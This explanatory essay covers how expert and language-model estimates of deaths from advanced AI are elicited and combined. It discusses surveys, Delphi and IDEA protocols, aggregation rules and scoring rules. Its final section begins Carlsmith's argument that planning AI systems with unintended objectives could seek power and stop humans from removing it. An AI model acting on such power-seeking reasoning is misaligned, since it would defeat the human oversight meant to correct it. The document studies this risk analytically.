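# Expert estimates of deaths from advanced AI: how they are made and what they can support

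## How a death estimate is built from expert judgement

To estimate how many people advanced artificial intelligence might kill, researchers use expert elicitation, a procedure for getting numerical judgements from knowledgeable people about something that no one can measure directly. They rely on judgement because no AI catastrophe has happened, so there are no deaths to count. The practice is older than the worry about AI. *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) cites a 1990 risk assessment of five American nuclear plants, for which several hundred experts estimated hundreds of quantities over several years.

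The AI estimates cover harms that range from a pandemic that terrorists engineer with a chatbot's help to an AI takeover, in which AI systems gain control of the world against human wishes. In conversation, people often call the numbers P(doom), meaning a person's probability that AI leads to extinction or a similarly bad outcome, though speakers differ on which outcome they mean. A death estimate has to be more definite and include a probability, a death toll and a date.

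### No base rate to start from

Forecasters prefer to start with a base rate, meaning how often similar events happened in the past. In 2024 seven members of Samotsvety, a forecasting group, estimated the chance that various disasters would each kill more than a million people in at least one of the next ten years. Four natural pandemics had passed that level in the previous century (COVID, HIV/AIDS, the Hong Kong flu and the influenza of 1957–58), which suggests a chance of about 4% a year, or 1 − 0.96¹⁰ = 33.5% over a decade. The forecasters then debated how to adjust this figure, since medicine has improved but people may be less willing to accept restrictions after COVID. Their combined estimate was 22%. People who disagree with the count or the adjustments can still argue from the same four events.

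For AI, the forecasters had no past events to count. Their notes cite predictions from Metaculus, a public forecasting site, and their own views on how soon superintelligence will arrive. One forecaster combined three guesses: a 40% chance of superintelligence within ten years, a 70% chance of a million deaths if it arrives, and a 20% chance if it does not. Together these give a 40% chance of a million deaths (0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.2), but none of the three guesses is based on an observed frequency. Another forecaster admitted that their estimate swung between 0.2% and 20%.

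New technologies and new diseases often pose a milder form of the same problem. *Group elicitations yield more consistent, yet more uncertain experts*, a study of threats to New Zealand bays, describes emerging risks as typically short of data on both likelihood and magnitude. The usual defence of elicitation is that policy decisions sometimes have to be made before conclusive evidence exists. *The use of expert elicitation in environmental health impact assessment* calls elicitation one of the only options in that situation.

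That defence does little to show how good the numbers are. In *The Delphi Method*, Dalkey (1969) sorted the inputs to a decision into knowledge (a great deal of supporting evidence), speculation (little or none), and opinion, which falls between them. He developed his methods for opinion. He thought they might also work on speculation, but found it hard to see how "refined speculation" would help anyone make a decision. Much of the dispute about AI death estimates is over whether they are opinion or speculation.

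### From a probability to a number of deaths

The simplest death estimate needs two judgements from each expert: the probability that a catastrophe happens before some date, and the share of humanity that dies if it does. The date is the horizon. Then

$$\text{expected deaths} = \text{probability} \times \text{share killed} \times \text{population}$$

If an expert sees a 5% chance of a catastrophe that would kill half of the world's 8.2 billion people, expected deaths are 205 million. This figure is a probability-weighted average, not a prediction of the death toll. The expert thinks there is a 95% chance that the catastrophe kills no one because it does not happen, and a 5% chance that it kills 4.1 billion people. In a more detailed version, the expert assigns probabilities to many possible death tolls, and the analyst multiplies each toll by its probability and adds up the results.

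An expert's estimate depends on the time horizon they have in mind. A steady risk of 1% a year comes to about 10% over a decade and 53% over 75 years, so two experts who agree on the annual risk can give answers about five times apart if one is thinking of 2035 and the other of 2100.

Many surveys use threshold questions, in which experts estimate the probability that deaths exceed a stated level, and include no question about the share of humanity killed. The answers give only a range for expected deaths from events above that level. Suppose an expert gives a 5% probability to an event that kills more than a tenth of humanity. That possibility adds about 41 million expected deaths (5% of 820 million) if such an event would kill just over a tenth, and 410 million if it would kill everyone. Smaller disasters would add more. To narrow this tenfold range, researchers have to ask about more thresholds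 or ask directly about the share killed.

*Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) reports the results of an early, informal survey at a conference on such risks in Oxford in July 2008. Participants gave their best guess of the chance that each of several kinds of disaster would happen before 2100, at three levels of severity.

| Median answer | At least 1 million dead | At least 1 billion dead | Human extinction |
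|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligent AI | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| All nuclear wars | 30% | 10% | 1% |
| Biggest natural pandemic | 60% | 5% | 0.05% |

In the pandemic row, the probability falls more than a thousandfold from a million deaths to extinction. In the AI row it only halves, and it is the same for a billion deaths as for extinction. The conference participants evidently thought that if superintelligent AI killed a billion people, it would kill everyone. An estimate of expected deaths based on the AI row therefore depends almost entirely on the extinction answer. If one person held all three AI medians, and the population were today's, extinction would contribute 410 million expected deaths, and outcomes with between a million and a billion dead would add at most 50 million.

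The survey is a weak basis for a death estimate. Its respondents had chosen to attend a conference on global catastrophes, and the report plots their individual answers without stating how many people replied. Sandberg and Bostrom left out blank answers, though they note that some blanks may have meant zero, and they advise taking the results "with a grain of salt". The three medians also come from separate questions, so no single respondent may have given all three figures.

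### Delphi and IDEA

A conference questionnaire is one of the least structured ways to elicit expert judgement. In a structured elicitation, an analyst chooses the experts and defines the event, and each expert answers alone. The experts then see each other's answers, usually with the reasons for them, and answer again. The analyst combines the final answers.

The oldest protocol of this kind is Delphi, which was developed in the early 1950s at the RAND Corporation, an American defence research institute. The heise online article *Zahlen, bitte! Nuclear destruction of the USA with up to 360 bombs* traces the idea to the mathematician Olaf Helmer, who took it from an earlier RAND study of how well experts predict. Helmer and Norman Dalkey first tried it on seven experts, asking them about a catastrophe that had never happened. According to FactorDaily's *Making a risky decision without data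 to guide you?*, they asked four economists, a specialist in physical vulnerability, a systems analyst and an electronics engineer how many 20-kiloton atom bombs the Soviet Union would need to cut American munitions output to a quarter.

In a Delphi study, experts answer anonymously in several rounds, with controlled feedback in between, and the group's opinion is a statistic of the last round's answers, often the median. This is meant to limit the influence of whoever talks most, irrelevant discussion, and pressure to conform. In 1968 Dalkey tested the procedure on 14 groups of university students, who gave about 13,000 answers to some 350 almanac-style questions. More often than not, anonymous feedback made the group's estimate more accurate, while face-to-face discussion made it less accurate.

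Those questions had answers in a reference book, and the students at least partly knew some of them, so they are very different from a question on which nobody has any direct knowledge. Agreement among experts also doesn't show that their answer is accurate. Dalkey's *Experiments in Group Prediction* (1968) found that answers usually draw closer together with each round, but this would also happen if everyone were moving towards the same mistake. Sackman's *Delphi Assessment* (1974), another RAND study, judged conventional Delphi unreliable and scientifically unvalidated, and recommended replacing it with more rigorous questionnaires. Delphi remained in use despite the criticism, and new versions appeared. *Recommendations on the Use of Structured Expert Elicitation Protocols*, by Soares, Colson and colleagues, compares five protocols for health-care decisions alone.

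One of the five is IDEA, short for "Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate". It grew out of Australian biosecurity work, and researchers have since used it on questions about AI-assisted attacks. *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol*, by Hemming, Burgman and colleagues, describes each step in enough detail to show where a death estimate can go wrong.

Age, publications and reputation are poor guides to which experts will judge well. Past performance on closely related questions is the best guide, but it is rarely available. Hemming and colleagues therefore recommend a deliberately varied group of 10 to 20, since accuracy improves little beyond 6 to 12 people. In AI, the choice of experts can determine the result. A 2021 survey asked 44 people who work on long-term AI risk how likely it was that the future would be drastically worse than it could have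 been because AI systems did not do what the people deploying them intended. *Existential risk from AI survey results*, an online discussion of the survey, gives a median of 70% for staff of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit known for its pessimism, and 26% for staff of OpenAI. A similar survey of 75 people found a median of 10%. Among respondents who named an employer, MIRI staff were 5 of 27 in the first survey and 1 of 43 in the second. That difference can explain only part of the gap between the surveys, because the first survey's median was still 26% after excluding MIRI staff and people who named no employer. The second survey also offered a list of answers with fourteen options below 10% and two above 90%, which may have made low answers look normal.

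The next step is to define the event. Hemming and colleagues recommend specifying the time, place and units, and having at least two outside specialists check the draft. In the Samotsvety exercise, the rules let one event count under several headings. For example, a biological weapon that an AI invents and an army uses in a third world war would count under AI, biological weapons and world war. This rule is defensible, but it means that the estimates for different headings can't be added together. Even with the rule, one forecaster was unsure whether a war caused by AI should count as an AI catastrophe.

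The experts then make their first estimates in private. For a probability, each gives the lowest plausible value, the highest, and then a best guess, because people who start with a best guess tend to stay too close to it. For a quantity such as the share killed, each also states how confident they are that the range contains the true value, and the analyst widens or narrows all the ranges to a common confidence level. If an expert's best guess is 50%, with a range of 30% to 70% and 60% confidence, the analyst would widen the range to roughly 23% to 77% for a common level of 80%. The experts receive background reading after this round, because the numbers in it would influence their first estimates.

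The group then talks, despite Dalkey's findings about discussion, but IDEA puts the talk between two private estimates and uses a facilitator who asks what could make the answer higher or lower and does not push for consensus. In one example, a group estimated the number of crown-of-thorns starfish on a stretch of the Great Barrier Reef. All but one of the experts gave 0.5 or less, but the other estimate was so high that the group's mean was 10.16. After the discussion, three people changed their answers and the mean fell to 0.32, much closer to the true figure of 0.14.

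Discussion can correct an outlying estimate in this way when the expert has misread the question or missed a fact. The two surveys suggest that people with extreme estimates about AI often have a worked-out view and will keep it after the discussion. The analyst then has to combine answers that still differ widely.

### Three experts and four answers

Combining several estimates into one is called aggregation. The choice of rule for doing this can change the result substantially, as an invented case with 8.2 billion people shows.

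| | Probability | Share killed | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimist | 0.1% | 10% | 820,000 |
| Moderate | 5% | 50% | 205 million |
| Pessimist | 40% | 90% | 2.95 billion |

Each figure in the last column is an expert's own probability times their share times the population. The median, or middle value, is 205 million. The mean, which is the total divided by three, is about 1.05 billion, and nearly all of it comes from the pessimist.

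Suppose instead that the analyst averages each column first. The mean probability is 15.03% and the mean share is 50%, and multiplying them gives 616 million expected deaths, 436 million fewer than the previous calculation. The product of two averages equals the average over every possible pairing of a probability with a share, including the pessimist's 40% with the optimist's 10%, a combination that none of the three experts believes. The result is too low because the experts who think a catastrophe more likely also think it would be deadlier. The difference equals the covariance of the two columns times the population. When a survey publishes its average probability and its average death toll separately, readers can easily make this mistake, and they cannot correct it without the individual answers.

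The fourth rule uses odds, the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it does not. The three experts' odds are 0.001, 0.053 and 0.667. Their geometric mean, the cube root of their product, is 0.0327, which converts back to a probability of 0.0327 / 1.0327, or 3.2%. With the median share of 50%, expected deaths are about 130 million.

The same three experts' answers can thus produce an estimate anywhere from 130 million to 1.05 billion deaths, depending on the rule used to combine them. The rules also differ greatly in how much the estimate changes when one expert changes their mind.

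| Rule | Original answers | Pessimist says 80% | Optimist says 0.0001% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median of expected deaths | 205 million | 205 million | 205 million |
| Mean of expected deaths | 1.05 billion | 2.04 billion | 1.05 billion |
| Mean probability × mean share | 616 million | 1.16 billion | 615 million |
| Geometric mean of odds, median share | 130 million | 230 million | 13 million |

Dalkey showed that the median is always at least as close to the truth as half of the individual answers are. But it ignores how far away the other answers are, which is a drawback when an extreme answer accounts for most of the estimated deaths.

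Forecasters have long argued over whether to combine estimates using the mean of the probabilities or the geometric mean of the odds. *Average probabilities, not log odds* argues for the mean of the probabilities. Suppose exactly one of three events must happen, and three forecasters each give 50% to a different one and 25% to each of the other two. Pooling by odds gives every event 32.5%, so the total falls short of 100%. An expert who gives an absurdly small probability can also pull the pooled odds down without limit, as the optimist does in the last column of the table. The decisive point for death estimates is that expected deaths are proportional to the probability itself. If one of the three experts is right and we can't tell which, each should get a one-third weight, and the estimate is the mean of their expected deaths, 1.05 billion.

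Commenters on the essay replied with the example of a lottery in which nine people put the chance of winning at one in a hundred million and a tenth puts it at one in ten. The plain mean is about one in a hundred, which is high enough to suggest buying many tickets. They also pointed to results from Metaculus, where medians and pooled odds have beaten the plain mean on yes-or-no questions that have since resolved. This is evidence for those methods, but the forecasters had news to follow on those questions. None of the three methods is right when experts hold separate pieces of evidence. If two people start at 50% and independent findings take each of them down to 25%, someone who knows both findings should be at 10%, lower than either.

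For AI deaths, the plain mean of each expert's own expected deaths seems the better default, because expected deaths are what the formula is meant to calculate. The mean can depend heavily on the most alarmed expert, so a reader who suspects that this expert is wrong has reason to prefer the median. The safest course is to publish every expert's answers.

Six Samotsvety forecasters gave the chance that AI would kill more than a million people in a year within the decade: 1%, 2%, 10%, 16%, 35% and 40%. The group pooled the odds and got 9.7%, which its summary table rounds to 10%. The median of the six is 13% and the plain mean is 17.3%. The table's estimates of 2.2% for biological weapons and 0.00014% for an alien invasion each came from only three forecasters, despite being given to two significant digits. For the alien invasion, the plain mean would have been about 240 times higher.

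### Scoring, and where it stops working

In most forecasting, analysts can decide which experts to believe by scoring their past forecasts against what happened. The usual measure is the Brier score, which *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) defines as the average of (o − p)², where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

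The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means that forecasters expect to do best by stating the probability they believe. A forecaster who believes q and states p expects a penalty of q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which is smallest when p equals q. Some plausible-looking rules lack this property. *Forecasting* (2020), a survey of the field, mentions the linear score, which rewards forecasters in proportion to the probability they gave to whatever happened. Under that rule, a forecaster who believes 60% does best by saying 100%.

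A long run of scored forecasts also shows calibration, which is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events occur. For a well-calibrated forecaster, about one in twenty of the events rated at 5% happens. Checking this takes many similar events, and a global catastrophe provides at most one. Suppose the forecast period ends without a catastrophe. Of the three invented experts, the optimist scores 0.000001, the moderate 0.0025 and the pessimist 0.16. The optimist's score is the lowest and therefore the best, but all three do better than someone who gives every event a 50% chance. The outcome hardly refutes the pessimist, who also thought survival was more likely than not.

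Even that weak test depends on someone being there to run it. Let w₁ be the value that a forecaster places on a score that arrives after the catastrophe, and w₀ the value of one that arrives after the horizon has passed safely. The statement that minimises the expected penalty is then

$$p = \frac{q\,w_1}{q\,w_1 + (1-q)\,w_0}$$

If the two values are equal, the forecaster states q, their honest belief. If the event is human extinction, w₁ is zero because nobody will be left to collect the score, so even under a proper scoring rule the forecaster's best statement is 0%, whatever they believe.

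Timing distorts the answer the other way, upward. A question about catastrophe "by 2100" could resolve next year if the catastrophe happens, but it can't resolve as "no" until 2100. A forecaster who believes the probability is 5%, and who values an early score twice as much as a late one, does best by stating 9.5%. *Time preference effects in forecasting* (2026) examines whether proper scoring rules still reward honesty when an event has no scheduled date. When the horizon is many decades off, the forecaster places almost no value on either score, so scoring gives them little reason to think hard. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) concludes that forecasting tournaments are a poor fit for such questions, where feedback on accuracy is slow and good stand-ins for the long-run outcome are hard to find.

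One substitute is to score forecasters on how well they predict one another's forecasts, as Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) do in *Reciprocal Scoring*. A later tournament on extinction risks adopted the idea. Other researchers limit what they claim. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a Delphi study of 272 experts, says that its figures "summarize expert belief rather than calibrated real-world frequencies".

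The remaining option is to test the estimator on questions that have known answers. Hemming and colleagues recommend carefully made test questions for human experts, and Lorenz and Fritz apply the idea to language models, which they use as panellists in a Delphi study. No one can check a model's estimate of how likely a cyberattack is to succeed, so they had panels of models estimate how often an AI agent succeeds at a set of computer-security tasks, given other agents' results. The two strongest models they tested were off by about five percentage points on average. The panellists' stated ranges did worse, containing the true value in only 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the test, though Lorenz and Fritz warn against reading those ranges as calibrated intervals. On one of the three tests, the largest error came when the agent was better than every agent the panel had seen, so the panel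 had to extrapolate. Estimating deaths from an AI catastrophe also requires extrapolating, but much further beyond what has been observed.

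## One extinction question put to researchers, an audience and language models

Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in October 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. They asked roughly half of them for the probability that future advances in AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Disempowerment means that humanity permanently loses control over its future, whether or not people die. The median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. In 2026 other researchers put a slightly altered version of the question to an audience at Harvard, whose mean answer was 50.5%. They also put the original version to 241 language models, the systems behind chatbots, whose median answer was 10%.

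### The 2023 survey and its other wordings

The survey team wrote to about 20,000 people, everyone they could reach who had recently published in six leading AI venues. They offered payment, described the topic only as the future of AI progress, and got replies from 15%. They randomly gave each respondent one of three versions of the extinction question to test how much wording matters. They also asked all respondents to assume that machines will one day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and then to divide 100% probability among five long-run outcomes, from extremely good to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

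| Outcome | Respondents | Median | Share answering 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction or disempowerment from AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| The same, through human inability to control AI | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| The same as the first, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |
| Extremely bad outcome, given machines better at every task | 2,704 | 5% | 38% |

Losing control of AI is only one way AI could end or disempower humanity, so the second probability can't logically be higher than the first, but its median is twice as high. The doubling exaggerates the difference between the answers, because people mostly answer in round numbers and the median jumps from 5% to 10% once half the group says 10% or more. The share who said 10% or more was 47% for the first question and 51% for the second, a difference small enough to be chance.

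The median's tendency to stay at the same value can also hide real changes in the answers. Between 2022 and 2023, the share of respondents who gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome fell from 48% to 38%, and the mean estimate fell from 14% to 9%. The median stayed at 5%, the same as in 2016.

Format had a larger effect on the means. The question about five outcomes assumes very capable machines exist and covers any extremely bad result, so its answers should be at least as high as those to the first wording. But its mean was 9%, compared with 16.2% for the first wording. Everyone who answered the first wording also received this question, so differences between groups probably don't explain the gap. Respondents may have assigned disaster a lower probability because any probability they gave it had to come from another outcome, or they may have counted some kinds of disempowerment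 as merely "on balance bad". Both formats are reasonable, but switching from the first to the second would cut an estimate of expected deaths based on the mean almost in half.

Answers about timing shifted even more. Respondents gave a 50% chance that machines could outperform people at every task by 2047. For machines being able to do every occupation, which is nearly the same event, they put the 50% date at 2116. Grace and colleagues take such gaps as a sign that even the combined answer to a question is not an accurate guide.

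### Why the mean is three times the median

A minority of very high answers pulls the mean up, and low answers can't offset them because a probability can't go below zero. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports that the middle 90% of the researchers' answers to the first wording ran from 0% to 70%. Half of the answers were 5% or lower, so they contribute at most 2.5 percentage points to the mean of 16.2%. The other half must contribute at least 13.7 points, so they average at least 27%. The top twentieth of answers, all 70% or higher, contribute at least 3.5 points, more than the lower half.

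An analyst can't directly take the geometric mean of the odds instead, because some respondents answered 0% and some 100%. Those answers correspond to odds of zero and infinity, whose product is undefined. The analyst would first have to replace them with less extreme answers, and the result would depend on the replacements.

### Why the answers give no death toll

Respondents to the first wording gave a probability, but not a death toll or a date. The median answer of 5% implies 410 million expected deaths in a population of 8.2 billion if the respondent was thinking only of extinction, and none if they were imagining a world in which AI systems make all the decisions and people live on without a say. The mean is likewise compatible with anything from zero to 1.33 billion expected deaths. An AI-assisted pandemic that killed a billion people but left the survivors in charge would not count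 under this wording.

Katja Grace, who led the survey, chose the broad phrase because she was interested in anything that amounts to the end of humanity. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, her reply to critics of the survey, she accepts that nobody can tell how much of the probability respondents gave was for literal extinction. She sees some evidence that the fraction is low, since several respondents commented on other outcomes. She also warns that "extinction" may bring different causes to mind than "disempowerment" does, so respondents who focused on different parts of the phrase may have been estimating quite different events.

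### Whether asking for a probability creates the concern

After newspapers reported the 5% figure, Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objected that the survey may have been biased towards an alarmist view. Worried researchers may have been more likely to reply. But AI Impacts points out that the invitation did not mention risk and that 95% of the people who answered any question reached the end. Only 10.3% said they were particularly interested in the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. The median was still 5% among respondents who had thought only a little or very little about those impacts.

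These checks make it unlikely that a committed minority produced the median. They are much weaker evidence about the 85% who did not reply. A few extra respondents with very high answers would raise the mean more than the median.

A more basic objection is that people produce a probability because someone has asked them for one. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) criticise the 2023 survey for treating researchers as if they had special knowledge of the future, and for not letting them frame the risks in their own way. In the summer of 2024 this team at University College London (UCL) invited 99,516 people who had recently published AI papers to take a different survey, which included the open question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" They sorted 3,718 written answers into categories, assigning each answer up to three.

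| Worry | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Jobs | 7.1% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |
| Disempowerment | 1.0% |

The 3.4% depends partly on how the answers were sorted into categories. The 2023 question covered disempowerment as well as extinction, and one version asked about losing control. Adding the three related categories gives at most 8.4%, or less if some answers fell into more than one, though some worries about alignment are surely about smaller harms. The people who replied to the UCL survey may also not be representative of those invited. The team reports a response rate of 7.6%, which counts everyone who started the survey, but it analysed answers from only 4,260 people, or 4.3% of those invited.

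The two results would not conflict even if both samples were perfect. A researcher can give extinction a 5% chance and still worry most about misinformation, which is already happening. The 2023 respondents as a group did much the same. When asked about eleven AI scenarios, 86% said the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, more than for any other scenario, yet the median probability of extinction or disempowerment was at least 5%. *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, a Responsible AI UK article by the UCL team, answers "Our survey suggests not", but a question about each person's single greatest worry can't support that conclusion.

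Answers to the open question show that most researchers do not think of extinction first, so many of them may have worked out a number on the spot in 2023. The 5% median among people who had hardly thought about the subject supports both this reading and Grace's. It shows that enthusiasts did not drive the result, but it may also mean that people with no settled view write 5% when they have to give a number.

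In the 2023 survey, people who had thought harder gave similar or somewhat higher probabilities. This suggests that 5% is not only a reflex, since more thought might be expected to replace a reflexive answer with a much lower one. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) also found that the experts least familiar with AI safety research were the least concerned about catastrophe. Neither result is decisive, because people who are already worried are more likely to read about the subject.

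Respondents may also write 5% when they mean something far smaller. Grace and colleagues cite an experiment in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of almost a million depending on how the question was asked. The lower estimates came from people who had first seen examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and who answered in the form "1 in X". AI Impacts doubts that this explains the survey result, since a researcher who means one in a million would more naturally round to 0% or 1% than to 5%. Giving the same examples to a random half of AI researchers would test the explanation directly.

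The 2023 answers are also getting old. Grace ran another round in 2024, but its results were not yet out when she wrote the FAQ. In November 2026, Sandle reported in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (2026) that more than half of the AI researchers in a newer survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development. In 2023, 35% of respondents had said that slower progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. Researchers may have become more worried, but the two surveys asked different questions, and a preference about the pace of development can't be converted into a probability of extinction.

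### The same question at a Harvard book talk

On 11 March 2026, about 180 people attended a public event at Harvard University with Nate Soares, president of MIRI and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Soares argued for 13 minutes that sufficiently advanced AI threatens humanity with extinction. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him and raised counterarguments for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for another 13. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports the answers of 89 people who completed an anonymous poll both before and after the event.

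The mean rose from 50.5% before the event to 56.9% afterwards, and the median answer rose from "40–60%" to "60–80%". Most people did not change their answer, but 29 raised it and 6 lowered it. The changes depended on how much people had already heard about the subject.

| Prior familiarity | People | Raised their answer | Lowered it | Mean change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
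| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The audience's high starting point mostly reflects who attends a talk with that title. Kestin and Soares also changed the question, which further weakens the comparison with researchers. They told people to assume that AI companies "proceed largely unimpeded by external intervention". This makes the answer a conditional probability, the probability of one event assuming that another has happened. Someone who sees a 50% risk if companies are left alone, a 5% risk if governments step in, and an even chance of either would answer 50% to the Harvard question and 27.5% to the 2023 one.

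The attendees also chose from seven ranges instead of writing a number. Three of the ranges lay above 60% and only one below 5%, which may have made high answers look normal. To calculate the mean, Kestin and Soares counted every answer in the lowest range as 2.5%, even if the person thought the risk was one in a million.

The change in estimates is more informative than their level, because the same people answered the same question before and after. It shows that an hour of argument can move newcomers' estimates by 12 points. Their confidence also rose by an average of 0.8 on a five-point scale. The poll cannot show whether they moved closer to the truth, and some may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker, who was one of the study's two authors. The procedure resembles the IDEA protocol in placing a discussion between two private estimates, but the main guest had come to argue for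 one answer. The apparent fall among experts is based on only two people.

### 241 language models

On 6 November 2026, Kauk put the first 2023 wording, unchanged, to 241 language models from 33 developers. Each model returned a probability, a 90% confidence range, a short explanation and the most likely cause from a list of four. Kauk ran every query five times and averaged the results. The median estimate was 10%, and the middle 90% of estimates fell between 3.5% and 15.8%. Loss of control over AI was the chosen cause in 88% of answers.

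The researchers' answers had a standard deviation of 23 percentage points, five times the models' 4.6. Each model's figure was an average of five runs, which reduced the spread, but averaging explains little of the difference. Judging by how much runs of the same model varied, single answers would have had a standard deviation of about 6 points.

If 241 people had independently arrived at such similar answers, their agreement would count for a lot. Language models learn from overlapping collections of text, so they probably share many of the same errors. When n estimates are equally noisy and the errors of any two have a correlation of ρ, their average is only as reliable as the average of

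$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

independent estimates. With a correlation of 0.5, the 241 models are worth two independent estimates, and with a correlation of 0.1 they are worth fewer than ten. As in a Delphi study, close agreement may only reflect a shared mistake.

Several of the results look as if the models are repeating what people have written. In 18% of the explanations, the models referred to surveys, experts, forecasters or similar sources, and their training text may have included the 2023 question and its published answers. Making a model reason for longer barely changed its estimate, although it raised the upper end of its range. A stable estimate is consistent with a model starting from a familiar figure and then finding reasons for it, but a well-founded estimate would also be stable. Models released since March 2026 agree with one another more closely than older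 ones do, perhaps because they share more training text.

Simple copying doesn't fully explain the models' estimates. Their 10% matches neither the median nor the mean of the researchers who answered the same wording. More expensive models, which tend to be more capable, also gave higher estimates. For a typical model, the figure rose from 7.0% at a price of $0.03 per million input tokens (the small chunks of text that models process) to 13.2% at $16. This could be because more capable models estimate AI risk more accurately, which would be a reason to take the higher figures seriously, or just because their answers reflect more of what worried people have written. Release date made no clear difference once Kauk had adjusted for price. That is some evidence against the first explanation, because newer models are usually more capable than older ones at the same price.

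Kauk suggests testing whether the models' estimates persist when developers leave published estimates out of the training text, and whether the estimates vary with the models' measured capabilities. Without such tests, the 10% is better treated as a summary of what people have written about AI risk than as 241 additional opinions.

### Four models as forecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies and runs forecasting exercises, uses language models more selectively in its *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)*, a public dashboard launched in September 2026. The institute picks the four models that score highest on an index of general capability, with no more than one from each model family. At launch these were GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.5 Pro from OpenAI, and Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 from Anthropic. Each model does its own web research every week and submits probabilities with a short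 rationale. The published forecast is the unweighted median of their probabilities, which for four models is the average of the middle two.

The main question is much closer to a death estimate than the 2023 wording because it includes a date and concerns a global catastrophe, defined as an event that kills at least 10% of the world's population. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) gives the first results.

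| Horizon | Catastrophe caused by AI | Catastrophe from any cause |
|---|---|---|
| Within 12 months | 0.01% | 0.04% |
| By 2030 | 0.47% | 1.1% |
| By 2050 | 6% | 8.5% |
| By 2100 | 12.3% | 19% |

The forecasts in the AI column imply a risk of roughly 0.1% a year until the end of 2030, 0.3% a year from 2031 to 2050, when it is highest, and 0.14% a year for the rest of the century. With today's population, a 6% chance by 2050 means between 49 million and 492 million expected deaths, depending on how many people such an event would kill.

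The four forecasts for 2050 ranged from 1.5% (Opus 5) to 7.5% (GPT-6 Astra). Their median is 6% and their mean is about 5.3%, so the choice between the two matters little here. Both are well above the 2% that a panel of human experts gave for a similar question. The forecasts don't contradict the 10% in Kauk's study, because that question had no date and included disempowerment without deaths. Some of the dashboard's other series cover more than deaths. For example, one threshold for cumulative harm from AI-related incidents is 100,000 deaths or $220 billion in damage.

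The institute argues that these numbers deserve trust because the models have forecast other questions accurately. In July 2026 a model reached parity with superforecasters on the institute's own benchmark, ForecastBench. Parity means that their accuracy is statistically indistinguishable (de Neufville 2026, *Tetlock Among the Machines*). Superforecasters are generalists with a record of unusually accurate forecasts on questions that resolved within months or a few years.

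A separate tournament on Metaculus had a similar result. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a margin well within what chance could produce and down from 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. A team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by 12 points, which supports the institute's decision to use a few strong models rather than a crowd.

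Accuracy of this kind is weak evidence about catastrophes, because benchmarks hardly penalize errors on rare events. Under the Brier score, the expected penalty for a wrong probability is the square of the error. A forecaster who says 5% when the right answer is 0.5% has an average penalty of 0.045², or about 0.002. The penalty is the same for saying 54.5% when the right answer is 50%. Two forecasters could therefore have almost identical scores even if their probabilities of a catastrophe, and hence their estimates of expected deaths, differ tenfold.

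The models' forecasts may also echo one another or existing human estimates. All four models come from just two companies, and they can find human estimates of the same risk when they search the web.

Superforecasters are also a doubtful standard for questions about AI. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored predictions against 18 months of AI progress and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated it the most. A model could match superforecasters on a broad set of questions and still share that bias. The institute's results suggest that underestimating AI progress would lower a model's estimate of catastrophic risk. When each model assumed that AI capabilities six months later would be at the 75th percentile of its own forecast, the estimated chance of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2030 rose by a factor of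 1.42, from 0.47% to about 0.67%.

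## A catastrophe broken into six conditional probabilities

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), Joseph Carlsmith, a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, split the question of whether AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2070 into six premises. He gave each premise a probability, assuming the earlier ones were true, and multiplied the six together to get about 5%. The separate probabilities show some of the reasoning behind the result, which a single estimate of 5% would not. Reviewers and superforecasters later gave their own probabilities for the same premises, so readers can see where they disagree and how much the method itself affects the answer.

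### The argument and its numbers

Carlsmith worries about AI systems with objectives that their developers did not intend. Power helps with almost any objective, so a system that plans ahead would have a reason to acquire power and to stop people from taking it away. He limits the argument to what he calls APS systems (advanced, planning, strategically aware). These outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. They also make and carry out plans, and understand how power over people would help those plans succeed.

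| Premise (each assumes the ones above it) | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Feasibility: building APS systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
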